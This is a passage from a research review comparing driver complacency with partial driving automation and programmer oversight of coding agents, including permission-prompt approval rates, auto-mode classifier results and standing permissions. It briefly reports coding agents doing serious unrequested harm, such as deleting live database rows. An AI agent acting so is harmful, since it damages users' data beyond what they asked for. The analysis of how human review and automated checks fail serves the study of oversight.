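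Dissanayake and colleagues also did not vary how they described the agent. Their instructions warned participants honestly about the checks, but participants still left most of the silent defects in place. Every participant received this warning, so it is unknown whether it helped.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

Overall, there was no sign that a visible failure made inattentive participants check more carefully afterward. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. But the timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, compared with 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (*p* = 0.046).

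If this result held up, it would mean that a single success can undo the effect of a failure. It would also fit the older finding that people monitor a machine less when it performs consistently. But there are several reasons to doubt it.

The samples were very small. Each participant worked with the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, so the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six others. A few weak programmers in the smaller group could account for much of the gap.

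The two groups also had only two of the six tasks in common, and some defects were far harder to find than others. A group that happened to get the timetable task more often would look less attentive than it was. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty and still found a significant difference (*p* = 0.020), but they had to estimate each task's difficulty from only 11 or 12 attempts.

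The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. If participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, they fixed 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%, and a simple test no longer finds a significant difference between the groups (*p* ≈ 0.14). The researchers themselves call the finding suggestive. Someone should repeat the experiment with the same tasks in both groups and several times as many people.

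### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's experiment is much larger and concerns actions rather than finished code. Each of its 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. Approving the command did no damage because it never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was about the permission prompts.

Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode's automated check, which it calls a classifier. People blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows:

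| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both human review and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone.

People were also less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed than the ones it caught. If their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, but they blocked only six, perhaps because some of those commands looked harmless. More attentive people could still have raised the combined rate, to about 94.5% if they had blocked half of the commands that the classifier missed.

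Those figures come from people who saw every prompt. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might check each one more carefully, so the experiment doesn't show how much human review could add if a classifier handled the routine commands first.

The blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This seems to reflect habit or fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

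The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because the code wasn't their own and they may have assumed that nothing they did in a paid study could cause harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Ownership alone seems very unlikely to raise the figure from 13.6% to anything near 89%, though it might raise it a good deal.

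Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and it did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The comparison could therefore make a classifier that blocks too many commands look better than it is.

### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

Neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Anthropic varied how they described their agent or measured whether people who enjoyed using it checked its work less. In the closest experiments on framing, researchers show people the same code, tell some of them that an AI wrote it or helped write it, and see whether that label changes how they review it.

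*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI's change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19% for a person's change.

Programmers' behavior seems to change less. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, with some passages labeled as the work of a made-up AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at labeled code, up to 60% longer for a complicated passage. But they didn't read it in finer steps, as the researchers would expect in a thorough review. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the two. The researchers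 planted faults in the code but did not measure whether anyone found them.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. A note saying the author had used AI did not significantly change the engineers' ratings of the code or the author, or the number of comments they wrote. They rated the same code higher when its author had a senior job title. Almost all of these engineers used AI themselves. In earlier research at a Chinese technology company, reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated engineers who used it as less competent, but reviewers who had adopted it did not.

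Some engineers may not have noticed the note, which was part of a longer message, and Butler and colleagues did not ask them about it afterward. Some also left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one. Counting comments is a poor way to measure oversight, because ten remarks about spacing show less oversight than one about a missing refund.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closest to measuring missed errors. Its 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code change, which was sometimes incorrect. Labeling the change as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. If that holds for agents, a company could weaken oversight by encouraging people to hand over bigger and more complicated jobs,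 even if their beliefs about the product stayed the same.

These labels identify who wrote the code. They contain no promise that the tool will be easy to use, so they can't show what happens when a company makes that promise. Anthropic's method could test that fairly cheaply. Researchers could give half of the testers an introduction about saving effort and the other half one about their duty to review. With about 526 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the blocking rate from 13.6% to about 8%. They would need to show the dangerous command early in the session, because after 50 prompts the blocking rate is so low that even a very harmful message could hardly lower it further.

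## Records of everyday use in cars and coding tools

Unlike most of the experiments, records of everyday use cover weeks or months, which is long enough for habits to form. Their weakness is that people choose whether to use the automation, rather than being assigned to use it or leave it off.

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors and let people drive as usual for days, months or years. Earlier studies of this kind concentrated on crashes and near-crashes. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes a project that also records where drivers look during hundreds of hours of driving with the automation on. In September 2024, MIT researchers and IIHS released two studies of everyday driving, one of Volvo drivers and one of Tesla drivers.

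### A month in a Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90 sedans to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The owner's manual presents the car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, mainly as a way to make long highway trips more relaxing, though it says in several places that the driver is responsible. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers used video to record how often drivers did something else that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

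Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by date. The table shows how much of their highway time each group spent on these other activities.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
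| Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, and later more distracted, which seems to show complacency developing. But the later figures come from very little driving. In that later period, Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes and were distracted for about nine of them (24.7%). Group A's overall increase in distraction was not statistically significant, although its increase in eating, grooming and similar tasks was.

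IIHS's press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that was true only in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% of its time driving manually, compared with about 11% and 12% for group B.

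Group C is more worrying, because its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist throughout the month. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were distracted about as often as when driving manually, so the extra distraction came with lane-centering. The difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. Across all of group C's driving, much of the distraction was holding a phone without typing on it.

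Group C was also introduced to the car differently. Training for groups A and B emphasized where the system works and its limits, while group C's emphasized the potential benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before the participants tried it. In the first two weeks, the groups were about equally distracted when driving manually, but group C was four to six times as distracted with Pilot Assist on. We would expect this if an upbeat introduction made people watch the road less.

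Group C also differed in other ways. The researchers recruited it from people who drove more on highways, and its cars had newer software that kept the steering assistance on more continuously. Group C's drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. They may therefore have become complacent at the same rate per hour of use, but earlier in the study. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction.

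An earlier IIHS report, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), covers the same ten Volvo drivers as group A, so it is not independent evidence. After correcting errors in how its team had coded the video, IIHS reported that drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. In *Rinse and repeat*, however, the 17-fold difference is between the odds with Pilot Assist and the odds in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold over the month. Even then, group A had both hands off the wheel for only about four minutes of its last hour with Pilot Assist.

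### How Tesla drivers learned the alert

For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a small gray icon and a flashing blue light, with no sound. The driver could usually go up to 15 seconds without responding to this first reminder. After that, Autopilot showed red icons and beeped, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

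| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First reminders rose by 26% and escalated warnings fell by 64%. Learning to supervise the car should have reduced both, so drivers seem instead to have learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated. Around the first reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road and display rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. By week four, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

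The hands-on figures need careful interpretation because about half of the first reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor. As drivers learned how much force the sensor needed, these false alarms should have become rarer, so a larger share of alerts would have begun with no hands on the wheel. That could happen even if drivers took their hands off no more often than before.

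The rates suggest that drivers got better at satisfying the sensor when they were holding the wheel, but also let go of it much more. Multiplying the reminder rates by the hands-on shares gives roughly 210 reminders per 1,000 miles that began with a hand on the wheel in week one and 142 in week four, a fall of about a third. Reminders that began with no hands on the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles.

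Reminders didn't always get drivers to look back at the road. Drivers looked toward the road 77% of the time just before a first reminder and 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the central screen where the message appeared. They usually stopped the alert by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee. IIHS president David Harkey said people will do exactly this if they are trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds.

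The researchers examined only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so the study doesn't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. They also couldn't see where drivers were looking in about a third of the first reminders, because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the lockouts are weak evidence about typical drivers. The participants were also new to the car, so some of what they learned may have had nothing to do with Autopilot.

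### Larger and newer driving records

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern with more drivers in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, which combined four naturalistic datasets, two of them from drivers who already had experience with Level 2. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the system was on than when it was available but off. Those without Level 2 experience took longer on tasks using the car's own controls and displays, so some of the distraction in studies of newcomers may come from an unfamiliar dashboard.

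MIT researchers have also studied where Tesla drivers look just before and after they switch Autopilot off. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 occasions when drivers did this by choice in non-emergency situations. According to InsideEVs, drivers glanced away from the road more and made fewer glances related to driving when Autopilot was on. The comparison could exaggerate the difference, because drivers who have just taken control may have a particular reason to look at the road, such as an approaching exit.

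An IIHS road test gives some evidence in the other direction. Researchers attached a large teddy bear to the back of an SUV that passed the participants' car several times. InsideEVs reports that almost all the drivers familiar with Level 2 systems noticed the bear and could recall how often it had passed, which was not true of drivers new to the technology. IIHS concluded that Level 2 could improve awareness once a driver knows the system. However, this was a test rather than everyday driving, and noticing a large teddy bear is easier than noticing that the car is about to make a mistake.

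In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected the largest of the newer datasets, with 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking back control. They then examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following a car, leaving out those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. This does not necessarily show good supervision, because pressing the brake is often what switches the system off. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than Wang and Zhou's model of human braking predicted. This is stronger evidence of supervision, since it suggests that drivers notice, at least some of the time, when the car follows too aggressively.

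Cars often came closer to a collision just after the driver took over than just before. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

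The dataset contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't. Many of the drivers volunteered their recordings, and some used openpilot, an add-on system that can control the car in place of the manufacturer's own. People who install such a system and share their footage may pay unusually close attention to how it drives.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

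If drivers pay less attention with partial automation, they might crash more often, unless the system prevents enough crashes to make up for it. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tried to measure the overall effect in BMW and Nissan vehicles, in the research behind Harkey's comparison with heated seats. She compared police-reported crash rates in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022 for versions of the same models with different equipment, counting only the types of crash that partial automation could plausibly prevent.

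IIHS reports that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. The reduction was 54% for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. Taken at face value, these figures mean ProPILOT cut crashes by about a sixth compared with adaptive cruise control alone. Rogues with ProPILOT and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than unequipped Rogues.

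But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where people had little reason to switch ProPILOT on. Below 37 mph, its lane-centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

Cicchino identified better headlights as a likely reason for the differences in crash rates. Rogues of that age had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and those with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The differences were also greatest in the dark. In other IIHS research, headlights rated "acceptable" reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones. That doesn't fully explain why there were fewer front-to-rear crashes, which involve two vehicles, but people who pay for premium packages may also differ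 in how, where and when they drive.

For BMWs, Cicchino could examine only lane departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better front crash prevention. She found no significant benefit on highways or slower roads. An earlier analysis of insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found no significant benefit from either company's partial automation beyond what the accompanying features provided.

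None of these records shows whether the system was on at the time of a crash, which makes any effect hard to see. If drivers use partial automation for 10% of their miles and it halves their crashes during those miles, total crashes fall by only 5%, assuming the risk is otherwise the same for every mile. An increase in crashes caused by inattention would be diluted in the same way.

The lack of a clear benefit doesn't show whether drivers were supervising well or badly, because the system might do very little, or it might prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause others. The cars were 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the results, and newer systems may do better.

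### Safety figures from carmakers

Carmakers know when their systems are on, an advantage over researchers who rely on police reports. Tesla, for example, has long published how many miles its cars travel per crash with Autopilot on, alongside a national average. Comparing the two figures can be badly misleading even if both are correct.

The main problem is that people use partial automation mostly on highways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes. Suppose there is 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 on other roads. If a third of all driving is on highways, as in the United States, the average is about 2.3. A system that people use only on highways would then appear to prevent 57% of crashes even if it had no effect on safety.

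Other differences can widen the gap. The national average includes older cars without emergency braking, and a carmaker may count only crashes that deploy an airbag, while the police record many smaller ones. Drivers also tend to take over when the car gets into trouble. In Wang and Zhou's data, the danger often peaked after the system switched off, so counting only crashes with the system on would miss some that began under its control. A fair comparison would match cars by age, equipment, road and driver, and would include crashes that happen several seconds after a takeover.

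Makers also claim that monitoring can improve drivers' habits. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024) states that GM's engineers saw potential for the camera that watches Super Cruise drivers to encourage better driving. The Tesla study shows why this claim needs evidence, because drivers can get better at avoiding alerts without watching the road more. However, Tesla's sensor measured only force on the wheel, so a nudge could prevent an alert. Alerts from a camera that tracks the eyes are harder to avoid this way.

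### Approving, bypassing and rejecting

Coding agents keep records of people's decisions automatically. Besides the 97% approval rate for permission prompts and the 39% rejection rate for plans, Anthropic published figures on how many Claude Code users had arranged to see fewer prompts:

| Way of avoiding prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a standing permission for shell commands | 49.5% |
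| Users who had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% |

A standing permission can be sensible. A programmer who lets an agent run one harmless test command without asking has more time for prompts that matter. But most of these permissions were much broader. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so allowing any Python command is nearly the same as allowing everything. Some users may have thought they were only letting the agent run tests.

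The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. This could be because people grow tired of prompts, because they come to trust the agent, or because newcomers copy settings from colleagues. Anthropic doesn't say whether the sessions in which users bypassed prompts took place in isolated test environments, where a mistake does little harm, or on computers with valuable data.

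A 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful programmer and a careless one can both have it. If each sees 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous, the careful one might read every prompt and reject all 10 dangerous commands, along with 20 harmless ones that don't do the job the way she wants. The careless one might reject 30 prompts at random. Both would approve 97%, but the careless one would probably approve all 10 dangerous commands.

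Standing permissions also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. If users allow routine commands in advance, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, so approving 97% of them looks worse. But people who leave the prompts on may be the more careful users. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention.

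Users may reject plans more often than commands because the benefit is more obvious. Rejecting a plan can save the user an hour of work in the wrong direction, while refusing a command usually just delays a job that would have gone well. The effort-saving theory would predict this, though plans may also be wrong more often.

### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also has a rough equivalent of a crash comparison. It examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

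This evidence is useful because it comes from real projects, but it has much the same weakness as the carmakers' figures. Users chose auto mode at the time, and may have used it for safer jobs or set up their projects more carefully. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it let through just as much damage.

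Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, since productive programmers may be quicker to adopt new features. The number of changes also doesn't measure how well anyone reviewed them.

### How scientists check generated code

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see most of these logs, so they usually ask programmers what they do. In *More code, less validation*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write code, most of them at US universities. The number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once was the best single predictor of how productive they felt with AI, explaining about 10% of the variation. People who had less programming experience or made less use of practices such as testing and code review also tended to feel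 more productive.

The results fit the worry that AI can feel most helpful when people check its work least. But the researchers did not measure checking or errors, and someone who accepts 200 lines of code may later revise most of them. The researchers have since renamed the paper *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, which is more neutral and describes the evidence better.

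*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzes 527 written answers from the same survey, in which respondents described how they had used AI for a particular task and decided whether the result was acceptable. Running the code was mentioned in 52.8% of the answers. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned asking another person to review the code.

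Researchers often don't know what the right answer looks like, which makes running the code a weak check. A program that averages the wrong column will still run and produce a believable number. People's confidence in their evaluation had no reliable relationship with the checking methods they described, but it was higher among those who were more confident in the tool or in their own ability. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more.

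The figures for testing may be somewhat low, because the researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant automated tests, and because people leave things out of survey answers. Informal checking was common among scientists long before AI. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed scientists and examined logs of their conversations with AI. The scientists interviewed also checked code mostly informally, and some asked the AI to explain its own code.

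These surveys also describe an older way of working. The scientists answered in the summer of 2025, and most used ChatGPT in a web browser, so they had to copy code into their own programs. Very few used an agent. Copying gave them at least one chance to look at the code, and an agent can remove that chance.

### Drivers and programmers adapt to the check

Both drivers and programmers found ways to satisfy a check with less effort. Tesla's sensor could not measure attention, so it measured force on the wheel, and drivers learned to apply that force. Similarly, a permission prompt records a click, which a programmer can make without reading the prompt.

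Drivers and programmers adapted differently because the products gave them different options. Autopilot kept prompting drivers for as long as it was on, so they learned when to respond, and even those who wanted to stop watching had to return to the wheel every so often. Claude Code let programmers answer once for all later commands of the same kind, or turn the prompts off altogether, so a programmer who had granted a broad permission might never see another prompt for a shell command.

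A frequent check can be worse than an occasional one if it leads people to turn it off. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because frequent permission requests were pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. Gusto could fall back on an automated check, but a company without one might get more oversight by asking engineers to approve fewer actions, if they would then leave the prompts on.

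### Who switches it on, and when

People choose when to use automation, which makes it hard to tell how it affects them. Imagine a driver who spends 12 minutes of every hour on the highway eating, whether or not his car has partial automation. If he switches the system on for 20 minutes of the hour and does all his eating then, he will be distracted for 60% of the time with it on and none of the time with it off. The automation would appear to cause his distraction, even though he would eat for just as long without it.

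Results from Group C of the Volvo study hint at something like this. The group's drivers used Pilot Assist for 44% of their highway time in the first two weeks and 24% in the last two. If Pilot Assist were causing their distraction, the total should have fallen noticeably as they used it less. It barely changed, from 23% to 22% of all highway time, because they became more distracted when driving manually. They may have been shifting distractions between assisted and manual driving, although they may also have been getting more comfortable with a borrowed car. The group had only nine drivers, which is too few to tell.

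Even if drivers only shift their distractions to times when the automation is on, the shift could affect safety. Eating on a straight, empty highway with lane-centering on may be safer than eating while steering through traffic. The shift is more dangerous if drivers save longer or more absorbing tasks for automated driving, or trust the automation in situations it can't handle.

The timing of the switch is not random either. *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) reports that Bridge Zhao and Pnina Gershon of MIT found changes in drivers' behavior, the car's motion and the surrounding conditions several seconds before control passes between person and machine. Any difference between the minutes before and after a switch may therefore reflect different driving conditions as well as different levels of automation.

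*Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) announces a project that tracks more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each to find out whether they deliberately switch on Level 2 automation when they plan to do something distracting or start to feel drowsy. If they do, that choice will explain part of the difference between driving with the system on and off.

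A bigger study of the same kind still won't show much about the effect of framing. Drivers of a given car all see the same brand name on the dashboard and much the same advertising, so there is no group that bought the same system under a plainer description. Comparing a Tesla with a Volvo doesn't solve this, because the cars, alerts and buyers differ as well as the marketing.

Software companies could study the effect of framing better, since they can change what users see without changing the product. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, it left the mode optional for large enterprises for some weeks. The company could compare how the two groups' habits changed in that time, such as how often they rejected plans or found mistakes in finished code. But the new default also replaced one kind of check with another, so this comparison couldn't isolate the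 effect of framing.

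## What users report about comfort and enjoyment

Usage records show that drivers nudge the wheel and programmers click through prompts, but not how they feel while doing it. Enjoyment might make people check less, or it might accompany trust and habit, which would reduce checking anyway.

Several different feelings could affect how people supervise automation, though not necessarily in the same way. One driver may enjoy the ride, while another just finds traffic jams less stressful. A programmer may be too absorbed in designing a program to read an agent's prompts, or may read them and resent the interruption. Resentment gives people a reason to turn checks off, but relief from stress might make them better supervisors by leaving them less tired. Most surveys ask about comfort or confidence instead of these specific feelings, and the answers partly reflect what people believe is safe.

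### Comfort and beliefs about safety

For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems in 2021. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for driving with the system on and the second with it off.

| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
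|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Texted at least sometimes | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Thought texting was safe | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |
| Looked away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
| Thought looking away that long was safe | 76% / 9% | 27% / 5% | 36% / 4% |

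Some drivers texted even though they didn't think it was safe. With Autopilot on, 44% texted but only 32% thought it was safe, so at least 12% texted against their own judgment, perhaps out of enjoyment or habit. With Autopilot off, the same calculation gives at least 15%. The share who thought texting was safe changed more, rising about tenfold when the system was on. The answers therefore suggest that automation changes what drivers believe is safe, more than that it tempts them to do things they consider dangerous. Alternatively, drivers may have texted first and decided it was safe after nothing went wrong.

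Autopilot users were far more comfortable than ProPILOT users with not watching the road, even though a larger share of them had needed to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected (48% compared with 23%).

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that marketing contributed to the differences between the owner groups. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. But Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving, and its owners tended to be older than Tesla owners. ProPILOT lets drivers steer without switching off its lane-centering, which may keep them more involved. The survey can't separate the effect of the commercials from the effects of these other differences.

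### An easy system and a demanding one

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022. Most had both Autopilot, which is mainly for highways, and FSD Beta, an unfinished Level 2 system that also drove on city streets. The table shows how many users mentioned each experience.

| | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
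|---|---|---|
| Workload | 73 mentioned a decrease | 25 mentioned an increase |
| Stress | 33 mentioned a decrease | 19 mentioned an increase |
| Supervision | 46 mentioned complacency | 31 mentioned being readier to take over |

One user liked Autopilot because it meant "a lot less brain work." Another described using FSD Beta as "more like a job." A third user estimated that they gave Autopilot 80% of their normal attention and FSD Beta 200%.

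Drivers found Autopilot more relaxing than FSD Beta and watched it less. This is consistent with comfort reducing supervision, but Autopilot was also more reliable and used on simpler roads, so drivers had good reasons both to relax and to watch it less. FSD Beta made so many mistakes that one person reported 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip.

FSD Beta also shows that a bold name doesn't always make drivers complacent. Tesla called the system "Full Self-Driving", but it warned new users by email that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time." One interviewee described the system in almost the same words. The warning may have helped, although drivers would have learned the same thing from the car's repeated mistakes. Tesla had also chosen many of these drivers for their high safety scores.

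In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*, a journalist who has tested every version of FSD reports finding it harder to stay alert as the system improved. The journalist calls v14 the most impressive version and therefore the most dangerous, and accuses Tesla of encouraging complacency through its marketing. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the view that reliability makes people both more comfortable and less watchful.

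### Many users want safeguards

*Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* and IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describe a nationally representative online survey of 1,010 US drivers. More drivers preferred hands-on lane-centering than the hands-free version, and a large majority wanted to start each automated lane change themselves. Most were comfortable with steering wheel sensors and with cameras that watch a driver's hands or face.

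Many drivers expected hands-free lane-centering to be more stressful than the hands-on version. But some who preferred hands-free driving said it would give them more opportunity to do other things, which is the misuse that safety researchers worry about.

People may want a safeguard in general but dislike it when it interrupts them. Most respondents to that survey were judging features they might buy, whereas Mueller and colleagues asked people who already used them. Only about a fifth of those who had received attention reminders found them at least somewhat annoying, and more than half of all respondents called them extremely helpful. Lockouts were less popular. Of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users who had experienced one, 54 percent were at least somewhat annoyed. Users who had experienced a lockout were also less likely than Super Cruise and Autopilot users in general to say that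 lockouts made them feel extremely safe.

Reminders didn't always change what people did. Among Autopilot users who were doing something else when a reminder came, 36% said they did such things less often afterward, but 19% said more often. No more than 6% of any group said they had done something to stop the reminders so they could carry on. Evasion seemed more common among the Tesla users Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed. Of these, 21 described driving hands-free with Autopilot, in some cases with a weight on the steering wheel.

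When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with restricted powers, visible actions or changes that are easy to undo. These safeguards might appeal to developers because they make close supervision less necessary.

### Whether less fatigue improves supervision

A driver who doesn't have to make constant small steering corrections might have more attention left for traffic. Forty-seven of the Tesla users said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, about as many as mentioned complacency. Some described watching nearby cars more closely. Fifteen also said they drove less aggressively, which could make them safer even if they were no more attentive.

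Other research partly supports this idea. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a review that found automation could either raise or lower drivers' awareness. In an Autopilot study they describe, drivers used to automation reported a lighter workload, although an objective measure showed a heavier one, particularly in complex traffic. The researchers linked the extra workload to active monitoring. Drivers can therefore feel relieved while working hard at supervision. The finding that drivers familiar with Level 2 noticed a teddy bear on a passing car also supports this.

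However, drivers can be aware of their surroundings without being aware of what the car is about to do. One interviewee used the spare attention to count how many other drivers were on their phones. That person was looking outside the car but may not have been any readier to take over.

Drivers may also offset the reduction in fatigue by driving for longer. Forty-four interviewees said Autopilot led them to make more or longer trips. One described driving for 18 to 20 hours and arriving "wide awake." Another briefly nodded off after 17 or 18 hours, and only then decided to take the weight off the steering wheel. If automation halves the fatigue from each hour of driving but people drive for twice as long, they end up just as tired.

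### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said, for each, whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI's ability to do it. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples.

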